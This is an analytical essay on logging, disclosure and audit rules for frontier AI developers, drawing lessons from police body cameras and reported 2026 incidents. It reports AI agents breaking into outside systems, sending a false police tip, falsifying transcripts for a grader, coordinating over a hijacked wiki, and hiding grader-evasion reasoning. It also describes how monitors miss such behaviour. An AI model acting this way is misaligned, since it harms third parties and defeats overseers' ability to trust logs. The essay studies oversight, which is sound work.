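The usage figures are the most useful for checking a company's claims, because an auditor could recalculate them from the activity log. If a company reports that experts review 90% of changes to its training systems, the auditor can count the reviewed changes in the log. The governance disclosures are harder to check because they describe a company's general rules, but not who approved a particular model or what evidence that person had.

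Tiered access, in which the public sees a summary and regulators see more, addresses most of the concern about trade secrets. It does less to address the fear of embarrassment, since a company with weak safeguards might especially want to hide them from regulators. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but argue that the company benefits from finding its weaknesses early. They cite a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A written questionnaire would probably not have revealed them, because Anthropic could not have reported weaknesses it did not know about.

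Disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that must publish the results of every internal review may hold fewer of them. Keeping the results confidential reduces this danger but also reduces public pressure on the company. A law could also require particular reviews, so that companies could not skip them to avoid bad news.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its models. Delaney and colleagues would tie updates to the safety case, so that a company reports again when something undermines its earlier argument for safety, and in more detail the more the risk has grown. This would avoid long reports when little has changed, but the company would usually be the one to judge whether its own argument had failed, so a fixed deadline is a sensible backstop. Charnock and colleagues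 do not estimate the cost of reporting, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the system, after which companies could reuse material from the reports they already send to regulators.

They are too optimistic that developers will report honestly. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, yet think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written statement could later be proved false. But the commercial and reputational concerns in their own table give developers reasons to slant a report, and a false statement comes to light only if somebody obtains the underlying evidence. A better safeguard is the kind of access METR had in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models for a report on the risks of internal deployment.

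### Opening the research itself

A far more radical design, called total research transparency, would replace most summaries with the research records. It assumes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development, so it is far from current law. Companies would do their frontier research in special data centres that log almost everything, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from these logs, and whatever left the data centre would also go into a free public database. In practice, the public would see most new algorithms immediately.

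Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret, as would some training data. To make the weights harder to steal, the data centre would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, copying one terabyte of weights would take over 11 days, even if a thief used the whole connection. Because the limit would only slow a theft, much of the protection would have to come from people noticing what was leaving.

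The main argument for this design is that regulators could consult experts who do not work for the companies they regulate. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share them immediately. But secret projects elsewhere could copy the research. The plan's designers very roughly guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this design, compared with 47% if auditors inside a secure site published redacted reports, and 14% under much stricter secrecy. If these guesses are about right, redaction protects less than companies might hope, because researchers who leave the site remember what they learned there.

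Privacy is easier to protect than trade secrets under this plan. Ordinary customers could use models behind the frontier without anyone keeping their conversations, while AI used for frontier research would leave a full record. Companies might still avoid experiments that could make their models look dangerous, since they could not hide the results. The public would get a very detailed activity log, but it would miss conversations outside the data centre, where executives could still decide what to build and which risks to accept.

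## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about company records and disclosure

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers or misused real websites, mostly during tests. The companies usually had detailed records of what the agents had done, but often nobody had read them, so some incidents were discovered only months later.

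| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When those affected knew | When the public knew | Who chose what to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Disputed | Hugging Face noticed it itself | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) | Hugging Face, then both companies |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Email sent September 10 | September 24 | Australian government |
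| Claude models break into outside systems in four tests | One in January, the others from April | Three in late July, one in August | By September 9 | July 30 and September 9 | Anthropic |
| Claude model sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | July | Within about two months | About two months later | October | Anthropic, without naming the police |
| Other unintended actions by Claude on real websites | Various dates | Various dates | Government agencies by October 9 | October 9 | Anthropic |
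| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Various dates | Various dates | By October 16 | OpenAI |

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. It is unclear when OpenAI noticed. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Hugging Face's security team spotted suspicious activity and that OpenAI says it did too. But iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only well after the attack was over and the FBI knew about it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI discovered the activity by itself, but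 late.

### Records that nobody had read

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its old test transcripts, which are activity logs of individual runs. In about 141,000 transcripts, it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The earliest, from April, had gone undetected for about three months.

The search also missed some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR, the independent evaluator. They recorded a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it real access.

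Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four again, so this one probably catches most incidents that resemble them. The result is weaker evidence that the search catches other kinds, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

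The office of U.S. Rep. Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is harsh, since Anthropic did find them in its own records, but it started looking only after a competitor was embarrassed. In the formula for police cameras, the chance that the misconduct was recorded was high, but until late July there was almost no chance that someone able to act would see it.

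OpenAI similarly found the Medicare breach through a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Both companies could do this only because they had kept their logs for months, which is a good argument for keeping them. But by the time Anthropic read the January transcript, the affected organisation had gone about seven months without knowing what had happened.

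### How Australia found out

The Medicare case has the best public timeline. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

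Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on September 10. Albanese made the breach public two weeks later.

The agency waited 83 days for OpenAI's email. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least 29 more passed before it sent the email. A legal deadline like New York's, which starts when a company discovers an incident, could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54.

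It is hard to see why the email took four weeks, because OpenAI already knew which website was affected, and the weakness that the agent had used might still have been open to others. OpenAI may have wanted to check the facts first, and it was reviewing an enormous number of runs. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, published advice about the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government site five weeks before that, but the government did not hear about it until seven weeks after the advice was published.

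OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and called the incident a "security vulnerability". The email did explain that an OpenAI model had used the weakness to read files, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But staff did not see it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Some of that delay was the government's fault. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how late the notification was and how it was made. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

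The public has this timeline because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled it in parliament. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so both the government and the company wanted to control the timing.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

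Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour and several others, such as getting around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a password-like token. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. It did not name the organisations and gave less detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

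Those are reasonable grounds for secrecy, much like the privacy of people who appear in police footage. But anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's account with the people affected. In Philadelphia, where news reports identified the police, Anthropic emphasised that little harm was done, while the police emphasised how long it took to find out, which would have mattered a great deal if the tip had been believable.

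### What outside investigators saw at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how their test was scored.

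METR received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and it interviewed nine researchers. This is far more than any regulator would receive under California's or New York's disclosure laws. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a much larger set. METR says the extra visits led it to expand and revise its report substantially, so a two-day investigation of the first selection would have produced a worse account.

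OpenAI set the period that METR reviewed. It ended on July 13, before OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own infrastructure. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem. The report therefore describes in detail what the agents did, but cannot establish whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner. METR could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

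The records had weaknesses too. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, because they thought an automated grader would read them. The cases METR found were obvious experiments that concealed nothing important. But METR could not rule out better falsification, which might leave no trace, or changes by agents to the message board itself. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day.

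This goes further than anything officers did to their cameras in Rio, because a successfully edited log would look complete, while a covered lens leaves an obvious gap.

Another difficulty was that there was so much material that METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to spell out that an action was plainly deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Human investigators could not have read as much in six days, so the realistic alternative was to read much less.

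OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. METR also says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Air-accident investigators do not depend on airlines to invite them back. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that AI companies should give investigators the same access and editorial independence that air-accident investigators have, or be required to by law.

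In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was in a stronger position because it ran the test itself. In 9 of its 43 test runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI published this on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. Anthropic had little chance to keep the incident quiet. But AISI was not a neutral observer, since it had deliberately left internet access on.

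### What Anthropic left out of its public risk report

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in software filters related to chemical and biological risks.

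METR reviewed the misalignment section of the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion can go out of date quickly because model capabilities keep improving.

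The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and reading them led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic need not have been trying to mislead anyone. Examples of failed monitoring could help people evade it, so there is a security reason to remove them, but removing them also makes the monitoring look better than it is.

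This was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not examine the logs behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing and they kept all their conclusions.

METR had much better access for a different assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives the main conclusions, and METR had the right to tell readers whether those conclusions depended on redacted material. Readers cannot weigh most of the key evidence for themselves, much of which METR says was open to several interpretations. They have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having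 to trust Anthropic's.

### Why counting incidents is misleading

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). This count does not show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than those of a company that has published three cases.

Suppose one company has 20 incidents in its logs, searches all the logs, and publishes 19 of the incidents. Another company has 100 incidents in its logs, but it searches only a tenth of the logs, finds 10 incidents, and publishes the worst 4. The second company looks almost five times safer despite having five times as many incidents. Police cameras raise the same problem when they lead officers to report more of the force they use.

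Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This seems true of Anthropic's four break-ins, and the Australian government learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI. The claim doesn't quite fit the AISI case or Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion before OpenAI said anything. Freedman and Hadfield use the incidents to support a bill that would license outside organisations to verify companies' safety claims. Freedman runs an organisation that works on this idea, but their point about hidden incidents does not depend on the bill.

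More incidents have occurred than the famous ones. METR had already documented dozens across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

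The shorter delays in discovering later incidents also don't prove that companies are getting faster at finding them. The January break-in took about seven months to discover, the earliest of the others about three, and the Medicare breach less than two. Companies may be getting faster, and they have certainly been looking harder since July. But a July incident that takes seven months to discover will not appear until February 2027, so any list can include the most recent incidents only if they were found quickly.

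There is also no comparison group. Every company involved kept logs, and all of them were changing their models and tests throughout the year. The incidents can show where the handling of records failed, but not whether companies that keep better logs or disclose more have fewer incidents.

### Lawsuits and investigations

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If the case gets far enough, the state could demand internal records on subjects that METR had agreed not to examine, such as what OpenAI knew about its safeguards before the test.

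The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Testimony could reveal why managers allowed a test to run with internet access or waited to tell the people affected.

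Governments also responded with new rules. The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems because of Anthropic's October report, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Australia set up a taskforce, and its government has more reason to introduce the AI safety law it plans for 2027.

These reactions make it riskier for companies to ignore what their agents do, but they also give companies another reason not to look. A company that never searched its old transcripts would have had no break-ins to report in July and less to explain to the FTC. OpenAI and Anthropic still had reason to disclose, because the organisations they had harmed might have traced the attacks anyway, and a cover-up would have looked far worse. That reason is weakest when the victim is unlikely to notice the incident, which is also when the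 public depends most on the company to disclose it.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters on December 4. It had reportedly already asked them how they test and contain their models. The outcome may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the strongest disclosure law now in force would not apply to the tests in which the agents escaped.

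## What the camera evidence implies for logging at AI developers

Like police departments, the AI companies in the 2026 incidents had plenty of records that nobody had read. But body cameras are very different from an AI developer's logs, and only some of the lessons carry over.

### How far the comparison holds

Police departments and AI developers are most alike in controlling the record of their own conduct. A police department buys the cameras, stores the footage and writes the official account. An AI developer builds its own logging software, stores the logs and writes the reports that regulators receive. Findings about custody of footage and discipline depend largely on the incentives this control creates, so they should apply reasonably well to companies. But findings about how much cameras reduce force depend on what happens in a few tense minutes on the street, so nobody should expect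 the same percentages at a company.

AI companies are in some ways easier to oversee than police departments. The United States has thousands of police departments but only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could assign a permanent team to each developer. Companies often take days or weeks over important decisions, which leaves time for someone to object. Their records are also mostly text, which software can search more easily than video. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal chat channels, documents and code to review the company's August risk report. An outside auditor with similar access could quickly find out which managers had seen a failed test before they approved a model.

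Other differences make AI developers harder to oversee than police. Footage of an arrest rarely has commercial value, but a log of AI research could help a competitor or a thief. Responsibility is also harder to assign. A video can show which officer hit someone, whereas a decision to use a model may emerge from a dozen meetings without anyone clearly making it.

The harm from AI may also be rare and extremely large, which weakens ordinary penalties. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. Even if it were certain to be caught and held fully liable, it would have only a tenth of the incentive it should have to avoid the risk. Regulators therefore need to penalise conduct well before a disaster, such as skipping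 a safety review, and they need records to detect it.

Finally, an AI company's logs record a second party, the AI model. This matters because METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing.

Logs often include a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning can be poor evidence of why the model acted. In July, Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written. The company later decided that this claim was too strong. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible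 harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Investigators should check a model's explanation against what the model did, much as they would check an officer's report.

### Activation: automatic logs and reportable gaps

Police officers can often choose when to record, but an AI company can avoid much of this problem because its software can log everything by default. The evidence that this would improve conduct is only suggestive, since nobody randomised compliance in Ariel's trials and São Paulo combined continuous recording with compulsory review. We have better evidence that people who can avoid recording sometimes do so when it matters most, as police did in the Rio raid. That is reason enough to remove the choice when doing so takes little money or effort.

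Logging by default can still leave gaps, even when nobody hides anything. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log or include in its automated monitoring of past activity. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and the episode ended with deleted jobs.

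Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to most internal use of agents and building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These measures should help, but monitoring only most use still allows the kind of exception that caused the problem.

A rule could require a company to log every run of a frontier model on its computers and to report any gap in the logs, including how long it lasted, what caused it, and what the model could access during it. The company could report brief faults quarterly, but it should report a gap involving training code or the monitoring system to the regulator within days.

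Finding a gap in a log requires a count from another source. New York's auditors found missing police videos by comparing footage with emergency dispatches. An AI company could compare its log with its computing records. If the computers handled 1,000,000 runs and the log contains 990,000, the company has 10,000 to explain. This comparison would miss a model running on computers outside the company, so it works best alongside strong protection against model theft.

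Companies also need a reason to admit to gaps in their records. US brokers and investment advisers, for example, must keep many of their business messages. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with 12 firms that had failed to keep texts from personal phones. Most paid between $4 million and $12 million, but one paid only $600,000 because it had reported itself, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025), a law firm. One case cannot show that the discount encourages confessions, but a company that expects to pay as much for reporting a gap as for hiding it has little reason to report it.

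Software cannot fill in a decision log automatically, because people have to write down their reasons. The closest equivalent to an automatic camera is a system that requires a log entry before it grants access. A company could block everyone outside the testing team from using a new model until a named person has entered an approval, the evidence for it and any objections. This would prevent staff from forgetting the entry, though they could still write a vague one.

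### Access: a copy the company cannot alter

Police records provide strong evidence that whoever holds the footage can delay or prevent scrutiny. There is less evidence on how much direct access would help, because no study has estimated what would have happened in Chicago, where investigators can open footage themselves, if they had needed to ask the police for it.

Securities law already deals with the risk that a firm will change its own records. Under the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a firm that keeps electronic records must either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change, detailed enough to recreate the original. An outside party or a senior executive must also promise to give regulators the records.

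Before these amendments, an outside party had to make the promise. The older requirement looks safer for AI developers, because the executive who controls the log might be the person under investigation. A copy held outside the company would give thieves a second target, but the company could encrypt it and let the regulator obtain the key through a formal demand.

Companies can also make changes to a log detectable with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

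fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(contents of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Someone who edits entry 500 must therefore recalculate its fingerprint and every later one. *AuditWeave* (2026), a paper on a logging tool, warns that anyone who controls the storage could do this. The solution is to deposit the latest fingerprint somewhere else at regular intervals. If a company sent the latest fingerprint to its regulator every hour, rewriting older entries would create a mismatch, and the regulator would learn nothing about their contents. This method cannot show whether an entry was true when the company made it, which is a serious limitation when agents can falsify their own transcripts, as some of OpenAI's did.

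Most people do not need to see the full log. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors get secure access to confidential material, including governance records and interviews with staff. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full audit report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. A rule along these lines could set up three levels of access:

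- **Regulators** hold the fingerprints, receive full audit reports and can demand any record.
- **Auditors** search the logs on the company's premises, choose their own samples and question staff.
- **The public** sees the number and length of gaps, serious incidents, and the auditors' conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues expect four of their proposed disclosures to be especially useful without burdening companies much. These four, which would suit the public level, cover how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to its training systems experts review.

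Companies already share some confidential material voluntarily. For METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March, Anthropic provided five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). For its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also planned to show redacted passages to technical staff and some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This check is useful because readers of the public version cannot tell whether a redaction protects security or avoids embarrassment.

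But a company can withdraw voluntary access. In September 2026, the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute. A day later, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its security incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports. The agreement is generous, since it lasts eight weeks with an option to extend and lets employees share confidential information. Still, Anthropic chose to give METR one kind of access and refuse a government body another, a choice it would not have under a legal rule.

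Even with good access, auditors can establish only so much. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and think auditors cannot yet achieve the two highest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the top level.

### Consequences: routine review and a sanction

Of the four design choices, reviewing records and acting on them has the best causal evidence, although much of it comes from outside policing. In Olken's randomised trial, telling people that they would certainly be audited reduced missing spending, while issuing cameras alone had no detectable effect on police conduct in Washington. The comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a company should expect its records to be reviewed even when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

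Reviewing a tiny random sample of activity is unlikely to catch the worst events when they are rare. Three of Anthropic's break-ins happened in a part of its systems where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity, according to rud.is. Those three incidents involved six runs. If the company had picked one run in 500 at random, it would have had about a 1.2% chance (1 − 0.998⁶) of catching at least one of them.

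Monitoring software can read every run, but it can still miss bad behaviour. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the run as a simulation. Auditors should therefore test monitors on known bad cases rather than rely on a company's statement that it monitors everything.

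New York's police supervisors readily approved the stops they watched, so people inside the company should not be the only ones to judge what the software flags. AI companies' safety staff may well be more independent than police sergeants, but their employer still decides their pay and promotion. A reasonable rule would have an outside auditor review all the most serious flags and a sample of the auditor's choosing, and would require the company to respond in writing within a fixed time.

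If a company uses a model in a way it had promised not to, a regulator could suspend that use until the company fixes the problem, instead of imposing a fine. The company would lose research time, which may matter more to it than California's maximum fine of $1 million, and the regulator would not have to prove that anyone suffered harm. Where regulators do impose fines, they should be larger for falsifying or destroying records than for leaving a gap in them by mistake.

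Sanctions also depend on who is in charge. In January 2025 the law firm White & Case suggested in *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025) that the change of administration might end the enforcement campaign, even though the recording rules remained in place. São Paulo kept its cameras running while discipline weakened. A law could make weaker enforcement less likely by requiring the regulator to publish how many records it examined and what it did about them, but no recording rule can guarantee that a government will act on the records.

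### Side effects and possible remedies

People who know that one channel is recorded can use another. Since December 2021, the SEC has charged more than 100 financial firms over unrecorded messages and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties (SEC, 2024). Senior managers were among the offenders, and some exchanged such messages with the junior staff they supervised (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications*, 2024). Many people probably used personal phones for convenience, so these cases do not prove that the recording rule caused them to avoid recorded channels. But they show that a strict rule, backed by large penalties, can still miss a lot of what managers say to each other.

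A rule for AI developers should therefore require a complete written record of the final decision, signed by the person responsible. This is more practical than trying to capture every conversation with microphones in meeting rooms. Auditors could then interview some of the people involved separately and ask whether the record matches what happened. That makes a misleading record riskier, because whoever wrote it would need several colleagues to tell the same story.

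AI agents can also communicate in places their developers don't expect. In September, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each agent's log might still contain its messages, but a monitor that reads one log at a time could miss a plan spread across hundreds. Companies would need software that looks for connections between logs.

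Recording may also discourage safety work, since a company that must publish bad findings has a reason to look for fewer of them. De-policing in Rocinha is a loose parallel, but no one has measured this effect well at AI companies. A law could require certain tests and, as aviation regulators do, protect companies from punishment for honest mistakes they find and report. Someone outside the company should decide which mistakes were honest.

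Written records can make people more cautious about disagreeing. This seems to have happened to newcomers on the Federal Reserve's committee once they expected the records to be published. An easy precaution is to have each reviewer submit a written opinion before hearing what the chief executive thinks. Regulators could see these opinions immediately, while the public might see them years later without names. Junior staff would still worry about their bosses reading their opinions, so some might prefer to send objections through an anonymous channel.

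The remaining side effect has no real equivalent in policing. If a company trains a model to produce reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model may learn to write acceptable reasons while behaving as before. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an early version of Mythos Preview reasoning internally about how to avoid detection by a grader, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the monitor's verdicts on a model's reasoning out of its training. But they will also want to train away bad behaviour the monitor finds, so this separation is difficult to maintain.

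### An invented example: using an unreleased model for research

Suppose a company called Northfield wants 300 of its researchers to use N7, a model it has not released. N7 can run experiments for hours and change the code that trains Northfield's next model. A rule that combined the four design choices might work like this:

| Stage | What Northfield logs | Who sees it and when | Where the chain could break |
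|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, days 1–7 | Every test run, including failures and abandoned tests | Auditor at any time; regulator gets a summary before wider use | Staff skip a test they expect N7 to fail |
| Approval, day 8 | Reviewers' opinions, the evidence, conditions and who approved | Board and regulator the same day | Executives decide in private and write the reasons afterwards |
| Daily use, from day 9 | Instructions, actions, code changes and human reviews | Monitoring software at once; auditor every month | N7's reasoning misleads the monitor |
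| Logging gap, day 20 | Length, cause and what N7 could reach | Regulator within 72 hours | Nobody compares the log with the computing records |
| Audit, day 40 | Auditor's findings and Northfield's response | Regulator at once; public summary at the end of the quarter | Regulator lacks the staff or the will to act |

During the tests, Northfield's staff instruct N7 to attempt 20 acts of sabotage, and the monitor misses three. The head of safety writes that N7 should not touch the training code. The research director approves N7 anyway, on the condition that a human expert reviews every change it makes to that code. If something later goes wrong, investigators will know who made the decision and what warning that person had. Under a looser rule, investigators might find only a statement that Northfield had considered the test results.

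On day 20, a team starts N7 through an old tool that bypasses the log. N7 runs for nine hours before somebody notices 2,000 runs in the computing records with no matching log entries. Northfield reports the gap and cannot recover N7's reasoning, but its engineers can compare the training code before and after the gap and undo the changes.

On day 40, the auditor picks 300 of N7's 5,000 code changes at random and finds that experts reviewed 186 of them, or 62%. The share for all 5,000 is very likely within six percentage points of that, so Northfield has clearly broken its own condition. The regulator does not need to show that N7 caused any damage. It suspends N7's access to the training code until experts have reviewed the remaining changes.

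If N7 had made exactly one malicious change, the same sample of 300 changes would have only a 6% chance of including it. Random audits are good at revealing habits, such as skipped reviews, but if a single change could do serious harm, Northfield needs monitors and human experts to check every change.

Timing is the weakest part of this arrangement. By day 40, N7 has been changing the training code for a month, and its changes may already have affected the next model. Longer testing before approval would help but wouldn't solve the problem completely. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, and the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Northfield's approval should therefore expire after, say, 30 days unless somebody renews it using evidence from the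 log. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions stop being true.

### Is logging worth requiring?

Someone can doubt that cameras improve police conduct and still want officers to wear them, because the footage helps to settle what happened. The same argument for keeping logs, even if they never deter anyone, is stronger for AI, where old transcripts have already revealed break-ins that nobody noticed at the time. Researchers can also restart a model from a point in a transcript, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently, which nobody can do with an officer. Text is cheap to store, and a company that did not record an event usually cannot record it later.

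Critics reply that records can make people feel safe when they are not. Minneapolis supervisors had footage of Derek Chauvin's earlier violence and cleared him anyway. A regulator that receives a tidy quarterly summary may assume it would hear about any serious problem. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company will misuse disclosure by pointing to a competitor's weaker practices to argue that its own are good enough. Logging could then replace limits on dangerous models and leave the public worse off than if everyone had admitted that nobody was checking.

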